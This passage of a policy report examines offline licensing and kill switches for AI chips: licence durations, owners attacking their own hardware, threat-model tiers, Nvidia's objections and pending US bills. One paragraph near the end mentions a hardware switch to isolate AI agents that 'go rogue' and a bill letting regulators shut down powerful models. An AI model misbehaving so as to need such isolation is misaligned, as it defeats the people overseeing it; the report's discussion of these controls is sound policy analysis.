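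A network fault, a clerical error or a cyberattack on the issuer could leave a lawful owner unable to use its chips. Petrie suggests licences that last long enough, for example several days, to restore communication some other way, such as by satellite or by carrying a drive.

Short licences make such failures more frequent, especially for large training jobs, which usually stop if one chip does. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, a job on 10,000 chips would stop about every ten days with daily licences and about every two and a half years with 90-day licences. Owners could reduce the risk by renewing early, but they would then hold licences in reserve, which regulators would want to prevent. A regulator concerned mainly with smuggling would choose short licences and small reserves, while lawful owners would want longer licences and larger reserves.

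### An owner with unlimited physical access

Offline licensing gives the operator of a closed cluster a strong reason to attack its own chips, whereas certificate revocation gives it none. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, 10,000 chips cost about $340 million, so an operator might well spend tens of millions of dollars on unlocking them. It would own the chips, could hire specialists, and would have years to work unobserved.

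Petrie concedes that the 2024 firmware design is open to physical attack unless makers also change the hardware. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, so he prioritises preventing cheap attacks that an owner could apply to a whole cluster. This may be enough against a smuggling ring or a small company. In a later paper, he warns that sophisticated attackers could target the single points of failure in firmware-based designs, and he proposes the multi-block chip as the answer.

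The 2025 paper mainly considers an opponent with about $1 billion and expert staff, working in secret and without state backing. It classes a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as an "ambitious" threat model, since a government may have secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses and experience in making chips. Petrie claims "strong resistance" to sophisticated attempts, but he has no physical chip on which anyone could test this.

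Scher and Thiergart say that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states and that on-chip mechanisms probably need better protection against tampering. O'Gara and colleagues adopt CNAS's distinction between three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on attacks and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend substantially but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

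A Malaysian cloud company that hopes to buy more chips belongs in the first group or, at worst, the second. A state-backed laboratory in China with smuggled chips could belong in the third. Offline licensing would add most to existing enforcement against such a laboratory, because outsiders have so little other power over it, but researchers also trust the hardware least in that case.

Ansari argues that the mechanism should be tamper-evident, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, rather than absolutely tamper-proof. An owner could break it but couldn't hide having done so. This is sensible for a treaty under which inspectors visit declared sites. In a closed cluster that no inspector can enter, nobody would see the evidence, and the chips would keep working. There, the protection has to hold without inspection, at least until the chips have lost most of their value.

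### The dispute over kill switches

In this debate, a kill switch is any control that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relays a report that the Chip Security Act, as its sponsors first wrote it in May 2025, left room for remote kill switches as a later measure. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes another lawmaker's proposal from around that time, which would have required AI chips to verify their location and restricted their ability to start up.

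China objected before any such law existed. In July 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that the regulator asked Nvidia whether the H20 had a backdoor, a hidden way to access the chip. Nvidia denied that it did.

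In August David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, told both governments in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars as well as in AI data centres. He cited the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws, as evidence that even a control meant only for the government can weaken everyone's security.

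Reber argued that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". He compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He considers features such as remotely wiping a lost phone acceptable because the phone's owner chooses and controls them. He would offer customers monitoring software that they likewise choose and control.

Some of Reber's objections don't apply to offline licensing. He objects to secret controls and to disabling GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge, but a buyer would know about a published licensing rule, and the chip would never have to accept a signal from outside. A rule for data-centre AI chips could also exempt the GPUs in cars and scanners. But he also objects to any hardwired control "beyond user control". A licence check that the owner could turn off would be useless against smuggling, so no design can satisfy both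 him and the supporters of licensing on this point.

CNAS (2024) had argued the previous December that such mechanisms vary too much to accept or reject as a group. Its example of a good one is Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that helps deter theft by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run on iPhones and MacBooks. The example shows that customers will accept a chip that blocks some software, but it is a weaker precedent for licensing, because iPhone owners don't need a government's approval every few months to keep using their phones.

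The multi-block design partly addresses the worry about a single point of failure, since no one circuit controls the chip. But the issuer's keys remain a central target, even if several institutions hold them. Reber's concern about hackers therefore applies most strongly to an attack that withholds licences from a whole country's data centres. Foreign governments might fear that the US government would do the same during a trade dispute.

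Supporters answer the market objection by comparing licensed chips with no chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing exports of chips that have security features, which would keep foreign markets open to US firms. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest that reliable mechanisms could spare third countries from wider export controls. This bargain would help buyers whom the current rules exclude but only hurt those who can already buy freely. The November 2026 rule extended export-licence requirements to more countries, so more buyers might now gain.

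By 2026 the term "kill switch" also referred to two unrelated things. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the developers of the most expensive AI models to slow them or shut them down. In September, Nvidia announced Sentry, a hardware "kill switch" that can isolate a misbehaving AI agent within milliseconds, according to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026). Neither would stop a smuggled chip, because the bill covers models and Sentry acts on agents running on a customer's machines.

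Supporters of the Chip Security Act have played down disabling chips. In March 2026 FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, told lawmakers that it included a clause to stop the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. The bill's June text is looser and doesn't rule out a kill switch. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act as the other two chip bills expected in the Senate's defence bill. McGuire expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. He says the Overwatch Act would write the limits on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

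Nvidia has moved towards closer monitoring of its customers but has not accepted a switch in the chip. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) lists the measures it announced on 30 November, which include a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board, and a national-security team to assess products and customers. Two other measures, the Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud firms and the worldwide implementation of BIS's remote-access rule, affect chips after delivery. Three days after the announcement, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).
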